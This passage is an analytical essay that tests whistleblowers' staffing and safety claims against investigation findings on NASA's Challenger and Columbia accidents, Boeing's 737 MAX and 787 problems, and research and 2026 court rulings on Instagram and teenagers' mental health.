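In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the common belief that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits the book with popularising the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation gets used to departures from its own safety standards.

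The process works in small steps. Engineers find damage that the design does not allow for. They study it, conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it, and present their reasoning at a formal review. The review accepts the reasoning, the shuttle flies and returns safely, and the damage comes to be expected. When worse damage appears, engineers compare it with the new expectation instead of the original design. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan saw this as conformity to NASA's norms rather than a departure from them.

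The history of the booster's nozzle joint, which also had O-rings, fits her description well. Marshall had predicted that gas would erode no more than 0.070 inches of the primary ring and 0.004 inches of the secondary. On a flight in spring 1985, it eroded 0.171 and 0.032 inches. This erosion led to the launch constraint that Mulloy kept waiving.

In the same year Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, heard that a leak test at higher pressure would minimise the erosion. But Marshall had already used that pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. The commission thought the higher pressure was probably making the erosion worse by blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings. It also concluded that nobody had deliberately deceived Moore. The people involved believed they had a remedy, which they would not have needed if they had been secretly trading safety for schedule.

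However, Marshall broke a written NASA requirement to tell the programme office at Johnson about any launch constraint. This is some evidence against Vaughan, but it doesn't show that anyone knowingly accepted a serious danger. NASA's reporting rules were scattered across many documents, and the commission thought the 1983 change might have led people to believe that an earlier order to report flight problems had lapsed.

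Vaughan's argument doesn't rule out staffing as part of the explanation, because it is mainly about motive. Managers who never consciously traded safety for schedule could still have run an understaffed safety office, so her view of them is compatible with the commission's account of the cuts. She also describes scarce money and time as background conditions that made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem routine.

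Her argument weakens the claim that more staff would have saved the crew. New safety engineers would have read the same forms, learned the same rules and sat through the same reviews, and they might have approved the same waivers. On this view, the number of new engineers would have mattered less than whether they came from outside Marshall and reported to someone else. Time to look back over all the flights at once would also have made them more useful.

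Her theory is hard to test against the staffing explanation because both predict that NASA would miss the trend. A fair test would need a period in which NASA had plenty of safety staff but kept its old habits, or had too few staff but had dropped those habits. The years before Columbia don't provide one. NASA reformed its safety organisation after 1986, then cut the shuttle's workforce during much of the 1990s, and the old habits returned over the same period.

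### Columbia

A piece of foam insulation came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and broke through the heat protection on the left wing. When the shuttle returned to the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing. Warwick reported that Harold Gehman, chairman of the investigation board, said the organisational cause was the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included "years of resource constraints" in its formal statement of the organisational causes. The Challenger commission's account of the contributing cause did not mention staff or money, so the Columbia statement gave critics of the budget cuts more support. But resource constraints are one of ten items in the statement, along with schedule pressure, reliance on past success and barriers to communication, and the board did not rank them.

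Elsewhere in the same chapter the board wrote that "chronic understaffing" helped prevent NASA's safety organisation from doing its job. The manager of the shuttle programme, who was responsible for its overall safety, had a safety staff of one. Yet the board did not list a shortage of safety staff among the chapter's 14 numbered findings, which focus more on where the money came from. NASA's safety offices got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, which bought their services. They therefore depended on the people they were supposed to check, and a larger budget from the same source would not have changed that.

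The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) considers whether tight budgets had threatened safe flight and finds "no straightforward answer". One analysis in 1994 called the early cuts a "healthy tightening up". In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had strongly criticised the plan to hand more of the work to a contractor, found that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later an independent team warned that the desire to reduce costs was eroding NASA's control of risk. The board thought that by Columbia's last flight the programme was "operating too close to too many margins".

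Paying for all the safety upgrades NASA proposed in 2000 would probably not have prevented the Columbia accident, because none of them dealt with the foam. NASA later cancelled or postponed most of these upgrades. The full list included better tyres, a new cockpit and engines that could monitor their own condition. The only upgrade for the fuel tank was a new method of welding.

Poor maintenance was more closely connected to the part that failed. At the launch pads, rain carried zinc from exposed primer onto the front edges of the shuttles' wings, where it made pinholes in the protective panels. NASA asked for $600 million in the 2002 budget to repair its ageing buildings and equipment, but got no funding for the plan. The board cited the pinholes as an example of neglect and blamed the foam for the breach. A whistleblower who blamed the damaged wing on the refused funding would have been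 claiming more than the board found.

The best evidence linking a loss of staff to a particular mistake concerns a computer model called Crater, which engineers used during Columbia's flight to estimate how deeply the foam might have penetrated the shuttle's tiles. Experienced Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had previously run such analyses, but Boeing was moving the work to Houston and few wanted to relocate. In October 2002 a NASA risk assessment predicted that the move would make missions riskier until the end of 2003. This flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the work without guidance from California.

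The foam was about 400 times larger than anything the Crater model was designed for. The board wrote that the California engineers "might have cautioned" against using the model so far outside its limits. It saw the episode as typical of the disruption that workforce cuts and reorganisation had caused. The episode is unusually good evidence for the critics because NASA had identified the staffing risk in writing three months before the flight.

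But the Houston engineers had noticed the problem themselves. They wrote in the last lines of one slide that the conditions were far outside the test data, with foam of 1,920 cubic inches against 3 in the tests. The slide's title suggested instead that the data showed the estimate to be conservative. The engineers briefed the mission's evaluation staff for 40 minutes, and more senior managers discussed the briefing for three. More experienced engineers might have put the warning at the top of the slide or refused to use the model, but they would still have had to persuade managers who had largely made up their minds.

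NASA was also short of time. It had promised to launch Node 2, the next major piece of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004, and the White House and Congress were treating the date as a test of the agency's competence. Columbia was due to fly to the station in October 2003 to help meet that deadline. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the emphasis on schedule, combined with "ever-decreasing resources", gradually led managers and engineers to miss signs of danger. Two flights before Columbia's last, foam had hit a booster, and NASA flew again without finding out why the foam had come off. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham reread the reasoning behind the decision to keep flying and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

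NASA might also have lost a second shuttle without any cuts. In 1989, before the cuts of the 1990s, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cited estimates that each flight had a 97 to 99 per cent chance of success. NASA flew 87 missions between its return to flight and Columbia's loss. Even at 99 per cent, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 87 flights is 1 − 0.99⁸⁷, or about 58 per cent, and at 98 per cent it rises to about 83 per cent.

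These figures are rough, and a NASA official told Congress in 2001 that the agency had since reduced the risk by more than a factor of five. They also don't show whether the cuts made this accident more likely. But the shuttle had never been safe, so critics who point to the cuts and then to the crash are wrong to imply that full funding would have made it so.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing through 14,830 feet when a door plug, a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit, flew off its left side. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug had moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came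 free. Even one bolt could have prevented the accident, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) traces the missing bolts to Boeing's factory in Renton. Workers there opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which lists the parts taken off and the checks needed once they are back on, but nobody did. Someone closed the plug the next day without the bolts, and no inspector looked at it because there was no record of the job.

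Opening a door plug was an unusual task that Boeing's procedures reserved for particular technicians, according to the NTSB's news release *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Nobody with experience of the task was on duty when the plug was opened, and none of the designated technicians was at work when it was closed.

The board said the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that its workers needed to follow the removal process consistently. It also criticised how the company had managed a decline in its workforce's experience, as many newer employees had no previous manufacturing experience. It found that ineffective supervision by the FAA had contributed.

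This is close to what insiders had been saying. Ed Pierson had complained that the same factory was short of skilled workers and time. The NTSB confirmed that workers' skills were a problem and that the problem mattered, which is much more support than most whistleblowers get. Better training would also have cost the company money.

But the board did not find that Boeing had too few people. The aircraft missed its inspection because nobody had told the inspectors there was anything to inspect, so doubling their number would not have helped. By Boeing's count, it already had more inspectors than in 2019. Hiring may even have added to the difficulty. If a factory with 100 experienced mechanics hires 100 beginners, it doubles its staff but halves their average experience. Payroll records would show this as growth rather than a shortage.

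Inexperience doesn't explain everything either. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were hard to follow, and the NTSB found that workers had been failing to comply with them for at least ten years before the accident. The problem therefore began well before the post-pandemic hiring. An experienced technician would probably have remembered the bolts, but might still have neglected the paperwork, as others evidently had.

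Investigators never found out who opened or closed the plug. We can't tell whether whoever closed it was a beginner, was in a hurry, or thought a colleague would fit the bolts later, so it is difficult to say what would have happened with a better-trained workforce. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, made a broader claim that doesn't depend on knowing who closed the plug. She said the same weaknesses "could just as easily have led to other manufacturing quality escapes", meaning defects that leave the factory unnoticed.

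### The sensors in the 737 MAX crashes

The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators agree that Boeing should not have let MCAS rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Pierson has never denied this, but he also asked why the sensors on two nearly new aircraft had gone wrong. Lion Air had owned its aircraft for less than three months and Ethiopian for less than four. Both had come from the Renton factory while he was warning that its workers were exhausted and behind schedule.

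In October 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee explained the sensor failure on the Lion Air plane. The day before the crash, mechanics in Bali had replaced the sensor Boeing installed with a second-hand one from a repair company in Florida. The company had set the replacement wrongly, so that it read about 21 degrees too high, and the mechanics' checks did not reveal the error. The FAA withdrew the company's licence. The committee listed the wrongly set sensor among nine factors that contributed to the crash, several of which concerned the design of MCAS.

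The strain at Renton therefore can't explain the false reading on Lion Air's last flight. Pierson's supporters can fairly ask why such a new aircraft needed a replacement sensor. Investigators found an intermittent electrical fault in the original, but Boeing had bought that sensor from a supplier, so the fault is weak evidence about the work of the people who assembled the aircraft.

The Ethiopian case is less clear. In their final report, in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed the false reading on a production fault. They pointed to intermittent electrical problems the aircraft had had since delivery, and said they had found no evidence that anything struck the sensor. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, thought it more likely that a foreign object had struck the sensor. The NTSB thought the object was most likely a bird.

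The sensor has a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that turns with the airflow. If a bird broke the vane off, the sensor would probably swing to an extreme position, and the heater inside the vane would stop working. The flight recorder shows that shortly after take-off the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15, and that the crew received a warning about the heater at nearly the same moment. An electrical fault could also produce a false reading, but that explanation would also have to account for the heater warning.

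The failure to find a dead bird is weaker evidence, because remains are easy to miss around a large airport. A bird strike therefore seems the better explanation, though it is not certain. National interests are also relevant, because the aircraft was built in the United States and flown by an Ethiopian airline. France had less at stake, although a French company makes part of the engines.

Even if the Ethiopian investigators were right, Pierson would still have to show that the fault arose at Renton and not at a supplier, that a tired or unskilled worker caused it, and that a rested or better-trained one would not have. The Ethiopian report establishes none of these links. When Pierson testified in December 2019, Boeing replied that no authority investigating the crashes had found that factory conditions contributed to them. After the Ethiopian finding, Boeing can no longer say quite the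 same about production faults, but no investigating authority has found that overwork or understaffing at Renton caused either crash.

### The 787 and Air India flight 171

Regulators confirmed some of the alleged defects in 787 production but did not connect them to an accident. John Barnett said that workers at Boeing's Charleston plant had lost track of defective parts, some of which he believed had gone into aircraft. In 2017 the FAA reviewed the plant and found that Boeing could not account for at least 53 such parts. This confirms that parts were lost but doesn't show whether any went into aircraft.

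Barnett also warned about sharp metal slivers that fell near wiring when workers fitted fasteners. FAA inspectors found slivers in aircraft that Boeing had declared free of them, and the FAA told Boeing to remove them before delivery. Boeing maintained that the slivers did not endanger flights. Barnett also said that about a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems he had tested did not work. Boeing acknowledged finding some faulty oxygen bottles from a supplier and said it had removed them, but the FAA did not confirm Barnett's failure rate.

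Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that workers had forced together sections of the 787's fuselage that did not fit properly. He feared that the strain would make the structure wear out early. Boeing had already admitted in 2020 that some joints did not meet its specifications. It stopped most deliveries of the 787 for much of the next two years, until the FAA approved its inspection and repair plan. The company and the regulator therefore knew about the gaps before Salehpour spoke in public.

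His prediction is much harder to check. Boeing says it put a test airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, several times the number an aircraft makes in its working life, and found no fatigue in the composite structure. Salehpour would object that a well-built test airframe can't show how a badly joined one will age. The 787's good safety record is reassuring about sudden failures, but airlines have flown it only since 2011, so a defect that shortens its life from 50 years to 30 would not have caused an accident yet.

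The first fatal crash of a 787 was on 12 June 2025, when Air India flight 171 came down seconds after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Some commentators immediately recalled the whistleblowers' warnings. The preliminary report that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a month later instead described how the two engine fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" about one second apart just after take-off, and both engines lost power. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not.

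The bureau did not say how or why the switches had moved, and at that stage it recommended no action to other operators of the 787 or its engines. It noted that the FAA had warned in a 2018 bulletin that the locking mechanism on switches of this type might not engage. The bulletin was only advisory, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspection. A faulty lock would be a design or maintenance problem, and neither Barnett nor Salehpour had raised it.

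Nothing in those early facts suggests that the fuselage failed at a joint. Metal slivers are harder to exclude in principle, since damaged wiring can cause strange electrical faults. Blaming them would require physical evidence of such damage and an explanation of how it could have produced two separate switch movements a second apart. The bureau's July 2025 report is preliminary and does not determine a cause, so it cannot confirm or finally rule out a link with the whistleblowers' allegations.

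## Instagram and teenagers' mental health

The documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook included studies of how Instagram, which Facebook owns, affected teenagers. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Instagram harmed many young users, especially girls, and that the company knew it. People have since used the studies to support three claims. The most modest is that some teenagers told Facebook's researchers that Instagram made them feel worse. The second, larger claim is that Instagram damages mental health, either among teenagers on average or in particular people. The third, made by some critics, is that the damage was caused by the understaffing of safety teams that Haugen complained about.

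The leaked studies show what some teenagers said, but not whether they were right about the cause. That is a question for other research, most of it from outside the company, and in 2026 for several courts.

### The survey behind "one in three"

One of the leaked slides read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure came from a survey that Facebook's researchers presented to colleagues in November 2019. Two years later, the company released the slides as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, with added comments on how the survey worked.

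The researchers had listed 22 "hard life moments", including loneliness, family stress and trouble sleeping. They asked Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries about six of these, chosen at random for each person, and whether they had experienced each one in the past 30 days. The experience could have happened anywhere, not just on Instagram. People who said yes then answered more questions about one such experience, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact.

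The "one in three" figure applied only to girls who had already said they were struggling with body image, which the slide's headline left out. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the question about Instagram and body image, so one in three means fewer than 50 girls.

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
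| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

These percentages come from Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021). In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, she pointed out that on 11 of 12 issues, girls with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram had helped than hurt, as were boys on all 12. She added that even on body image, most of the girls said Instagram had made things better or had no impact. That is correct, but a critic could just as easily group "no impact" with "worse" and say that 78 per cent of these girls got no benefit from Instagram.

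The sample is also too small to show much about body image. Even if the girls had been a random sample, the gap of about 10 percentage points between "worse" and "better" would have a margin of error of about 12 points. They were not, the researchers did not correct for who chose to reply, and Facebook accepts that the results do not represent Instagram's users in general.

Facebook's main objection, a fair one, was that the survey could not measure cause. The researchers had no comparison group of teenagers who did not use Instagram, and they asked girls to judge how they would have felt without it. A girl may know that she feels worse after half an hour of looking at other people's photographs, but she is less able to tell whether a year without Instagram would have left her happier with her body. She might blame the app for a feeling that came from school, or fail to notice an effect that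 built up slowly, so her answer could overstate or understate Instagram's effect.

But a survey that can't show harm also can't support Raychoudhury's claim, in Facebook's defence, that it "shows that Instagram helps many teens".

### Interviews and suicidal thoughts

Another presentation, from October 2019, was titled "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive". According to *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, the researchers interviewed 40 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States and Britain and surveyed 2,503 online. Raychoudhury reports slightly more survey respondents, 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers.

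One slide said that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this reaction was "unprompted and consistent across all groups". Facebook objected in its comments on the slides that the researchers had deliberately recruited teenagers with bad experiences. The discussion guide also told interviewers to ask how social media might make someone's mental health worse, so "unprompted" is doubtful, although some of the teenagers may have blamed Instagram before anyone asked. Agreement among 40 people chosen partly because they were struggling also doesn't show how common the complaint was.

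For the online survey, Facebook contacted users whose current e-mail addresses it had. It showed them 12 feelings, such as "Feeling like you're not attractive", and asked which they had experienced in the past month. It then asked those who ticked any whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram. The *Journal* reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

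Facebook had two answers to this. The more convincing one was that the chart left out everyone who said that none of their problems had started on Instagram, which Facebook estimated had roughly doubled the percentages. Correcting for that would give about 6 or 7 per cent in Britain and 3 per cent in America. The other answer was that only 16 respondents, about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed, had suicidal thoughts that they felt began on Instagram. This is a share of all the teenagers surveyed, rather than of those who had suicidal thoughts. Both figures can be right, but the share of suicidal teenagers is more useful for deciding how to help suicidal users. Neither figure can be at all precise, because both are based on only 16 people.

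The two presentations are good evidence that some teenagers felt worse because of Instagram, or believed they did, and that Facebook's researchers had told their colleagues this by the end of 2019. This evidence matters when a court is deciding what the company knew.

### Experiments in which people left

The best way to find out what people would be like without social media is to pay randomly chosen users to leave it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow did this with American Facebook users for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who left scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on well-being than those who stayed. If the scores follow a bell curve, that improvement moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

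Allcott and Gentzkow later joined a larger team that worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) covers about 35,000 people. Those who left Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election scored 0.041 standard deviations better on happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for only the first week. The gain from leaving Facebook was 0.060 standard deviations. The Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25, although the researchers called that part of their analysis exploratory. The participants were adults, so the experiment gives only a hint of how Instagram affects teenage girls.

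Meta had also run a smaller experiment of its own in 2020, called Project Mercury. It became public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a court filing by school districts suing the company. According to the filing, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves with others less. Meta then ended the project and told staff that negative press coverage had tainted the results, but some of its researchers maintained that the effect was real. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

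Stone's reply points to a real problem. People know when they have left Facebook, so those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But every experiment of this kind has the same problem, including the one Meta helped to run that same year, and it would have been a reason to design a better study or publish the results with a warning. The school districts chose which internal messages to quote. Even a flawless study of a week without Facebook would be only indirect evidence about teenagers on Instagram.

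Recent reviews of such experiments have conflicting results. Burnell and colleagues' *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) combined 32 randomised trials and found an average improvement in well-being of about 0.17 standard deviations. Lemahieu and colleagues' *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled ten studies of people who gave up social media completely and found no reliable change in mood or life satisfaction. When effects are this small, a review's result can depend on which studies it includes.

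Experiments on individuals might also underestimate the harm. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own still goes to a school where everyone else uses it, and may miss out on plans and gossip. Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided this problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) by studying Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. They compared the change in students' mental health after their college got access with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook was a different product from Instagram, and its users were college students in the mid-2000s.

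### Following teenagers for years

Long-term studies have the advantage of including teenagers, but the researchers cannot control who uses social media, so they have to look at whether social media use or mental health changes first.

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. In the later years, when a child used social media more than was usual for that child, symptoms of depression tended to be slightly higher a year afterwards. More symptoms did not predict more social media use. One would expect this order if social media contributed to depression, but the links were weak, with standardised coefficients of about 0.07 to 0.09.

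Cheng, Humphrey and colleagues at the University of Manchester reached a different result in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other over time* (2025). They followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester from age 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more symptoms of anxiety or depression later. This agrees better with earlier British work by Amy Orben, Tobias Dienlin and Andrew Przybylski, who reported in 2019 that changes in a teenager's social media use had at most tiny effects on that teenager's life satisfaction.

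These studies mostly measured total time on social media. That measure counts an hour of messaging friends the same as an hour of comparing one's body with a model's, and an hour on Instagram the same as an hour on TikTok. This could hide a real effect of particular features. It also means that any link between total time and mental health can't be attributed to Instagram alone.

### Why researchers still disagree

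In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), the National Academies concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Their committee accepted that social media could harm some adolescents and help others.

An average effect close to zero could reflect a tiny effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. Suppose that leaving Instagram would do nothing for 95 teenagers in every 100 and would greatly improve the mental health of the other five, by 0.8 standard deviations. The average improvement would be 0.04 standard deviations, almost the same as in the 2020 Instagram experiment. An improvement of 0.04 for every teenager would give the same average. Someone who says the average effect is trivial and a parent who believes Instagram made their daughter ill might therefore both be right.

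The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He relies heavily on timing and on how social media changed the lives of whole groups of friends at once. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, answered in a review for *Nature* that researchers had looked for large effects and found mostly small, mixed or absent ones. She also argued that some of the link may run in the other direction, with troubled teenagers using social media more.

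Experts on both sides testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out the evidence and the judge's reasoning. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who has long argued that social media harms teenagers, told the court that most long-term studies and experiments pointed to harm. Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testifying for Meta, said that the research did not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness.

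Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, testified for the state. Using a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils, he estimated that 21 per cent of those aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health problem would not have had it without social media. He put the share at 26 per cent for symptoms of depression and, among younger pupils, 40 per cent for disordered eating.

These effects are far larger than the experiments would predict, and there are good reasons to be cautious about them. The survey recorded social media use and mental health at the same time, so it could not show which came first. If unhappy pupils go online more, Ward's figures are too high. He could also adjust only for other causes the survey asked about. Justin McCrary, another of Meta's experts, criticised the analysis, but the judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and accepted Ward's.

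The judge also thought that Meta's other experts had analysed the evidence too restrictively and should have considered it as a whole. He noted that none of them regularly treats patients, though that has little bearing on a dispute about statistics. Kimothi Cain, a psychiatrist whose clinic had recently begun to screen for the problem, testified for the state that social media played a significant part in the conditions of about 30 per cent of the children treated there. A psychiatrist can ask a patient what happened and in what order, which is not possible in a survey, but she sees only children who are already ill.

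In a 2026 advisory that the judge quoted, the US Surgeon General concluded that screens are most likely to harm young people when companies design them to increase use, for example with infinite scroll (a feed that never ends). The Surgeon General recommended removing such features. As with advice to hire more nurses, a government can reasonably recommend this before anyone has settled the size of the effect, because the burden of following the advice is modest.

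On present evidence, social media probably worsens the mood of some young people slightly, and it plausibly does serious harm to a few. It is much less certain that Instagram explains a large part of the rise in teenage mental illness. The averages also don't show what happened to any one person. Even Ward's highest figure, 40 per cent, is below half, so a teenager who relied on it without evidence about her own life would struggle to prove in court that social media had caused her illness.

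### What the courts decided in 2026

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles decided such an individual case. K.G.M., a young woman known publicly by her initials, blamed Meta and YouTube for depression and anxiety she had suffered after using their platforms as a child. The jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, and damages totalled $6 million. Under the substantial-factor test, other things in her life could also have contributed to the harm.

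K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a trial meant to guide the resolution of many similar cases. Its verdict does not bind later juries, who would hear about different teenagers. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

New Mexico's case produced a jury verdict and then a judge's ruling, which news reports often treat as one. The jury trial ended on 24 March with a penalty of $375 million under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The judge had told the jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each. They did not have to decide that Meta had made any particular child ill, and the court had kept most of the evidence about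 statewide harm for the next stage. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, nevertheless describes the verdict as a finding that the platforms were harmful to children's mental health.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the question of harm himself, ruling on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a substantial contributing factor in a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico. He ruled that this made them a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community. He accepted that poverty, abuse, other social media companies and many other factors had also contributed. Under New Mexico's standard instruction on causation, a cause must be a significant link to the harm but need not be the only explanation.

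His ruling also covers the sexual exploitation of children. The link to Meta's product is much more direct here than the link between scrolling and depression, because the product's recommendations can introduce an abuser to a child. In June 2019 Meta tested which accounts Instagram was recommending to suspected "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, and found that 26 per cent belonged to teenagers. In an internal chat the next year, an employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80 per cent of the adult–child connections that broke the company's rules.

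Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. The state's expert had proposed 15 years of spending. Biedscheid cut that to five, and also reduced the sum because other companies shared the responsibility. Some reports give a single award of $942 million, which combines this payment with the jury's penalty. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that Meta said it would appeal, and that it had argued that its platforms did not interfere with any public right.

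Later that month Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, several days into a trial in California. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) dates the agreement to 26 August and values it at $17.1 billion, while *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives more than $18 billion. Meta will withhold $5.3 billion of the money unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements, according to Morris. Some of the money does not concern teenagers. Reuters, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'*, reported that $459.2 million was for older claims by six states about data privacy.

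Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' time on its apps, block their access at night and stop notifications during school hours, according to a company statement in Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial*. The settlement ended the trial before any verdict. Its size reflects how much Meta would pay to avoid the risk of losing, an amount that depends on publicity and the number of claims as well as on the science.

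New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the agreement. On 21 October another New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the largest of the penalties and the least related to mental health. A jury had found in September that Facebook had broken the Unfair Practices Act nearly 44 million times. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy of that name harvested Facebook users' data. AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* quotes the judge as writing that Facebook had falsely promised users control of their data.

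The case also covered Facebook's statements about its efforts against misinformation and hate speech, according to Khaama Press' *Meta $25 Billion Fine in New Mexico Privacy Case*. Haugen's testimony dealt with similar issues, but the jury was judging whether the statements were misleading. Meta's lawyers complained that the state had not proved that content moderation had harmed anyone in New Mexico. Even if they were right, a deception case does not usually require such proof. Meta plans to appeal.

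| Result in 2026 | Amount | What it decided about harm to teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, K.G.M., March | $6 million, from Meta and YouTube | Negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person |
| New Mexico jury, child safety, March | $375 million | Nothing about illness. Meta had not properly informed young users of the risks |
| New Mexico judge, public nuisance, August | $567 million | Facebook and Instagram contributed substantially to a statewide crisis |
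| Settlement with attorneys general, August | $17.1 billion, or about $18 billion in some reports | Nothing |
| New Mexico judge, privacy and content moderation, October | $25 billion | Nothing |
| Settlements with teenagers, October | About $7 million from Meta, by one report | Nothing |

### Settlements with teenagers

No second bellwether case had reached a verdict by early November. R.K.C., whose case was due for trial in August, settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then withdrew the claims against Meta without a settlement. The next trial was to combine the claims of two young people, S.J. and K.D.B. K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, said that using social media as a child had worsened her mental health and had caused or contributed to an eating disorder and suicidal thoughts. Meta settled with S.J. and then, on 30 October, with K.D.B. Snap, the last defendant, settled days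 later.

Meta's payments to the two totaled $7 million, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as relayed by Morris. About 9,800 similar cases were still pending against the four largest social media companies, including about 2,000 from school districts. Sources close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company had settled for business reasons. The agreement with K.D.B. was not an admission of liability on all the accusations, according to a Reuters report relayed by Sostav, a Russian trade publication, and Meta said it stood by its record. Because Meta settled, Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did not have to testify.

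R.K.C.'s withdrawal is just as hard to interpret. It might mean that the case against Meta was weak, or that the money from the other companies was enough.

### Staffing in the evidence and the rulings

None of the verdicts or rulings found that Meta had too few safety staff, or that more staff would have prevented harm to anyone's mental health. K.G.M.'s claims were about how the companies designed their apps and whether they warned users. The two New Mexico penalties were for misleading statements and failures to inform. Biedscheid's nuisance ruling rests on features Meta built to hold people's attention and on its poor disclosure of the risks.

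The scientific studies don't test the staffing claim either, because they compare people who use social media with people who use it less or not at all. A test of staffing would need to compare Instagram's effects when its safety team is small and when it is large. Facebook came closest with the "integrity holdout" that Haugen described, in which it withheld its protective tools from some users. But she reported effects on toxic content and on how much people used Facebook, not on teenagers' health.

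There is also reason to doubt that staffing was the main problem. The judge found that Meta had designed its features to maximise engagement. According to testimony in New Mexico, an internal report had described autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications as "addictive-like" by 2018. A larger safety team might have written more such reports, but executives would still have had to agree to remove the features. When several executives supported banning cosmetic-surgery filters, Zuckerberg overruled them. He also left a request for more well-being staff unanswered for months, which is better evidence of a shortage, though nobody has shown what the extra staff would have prevented.

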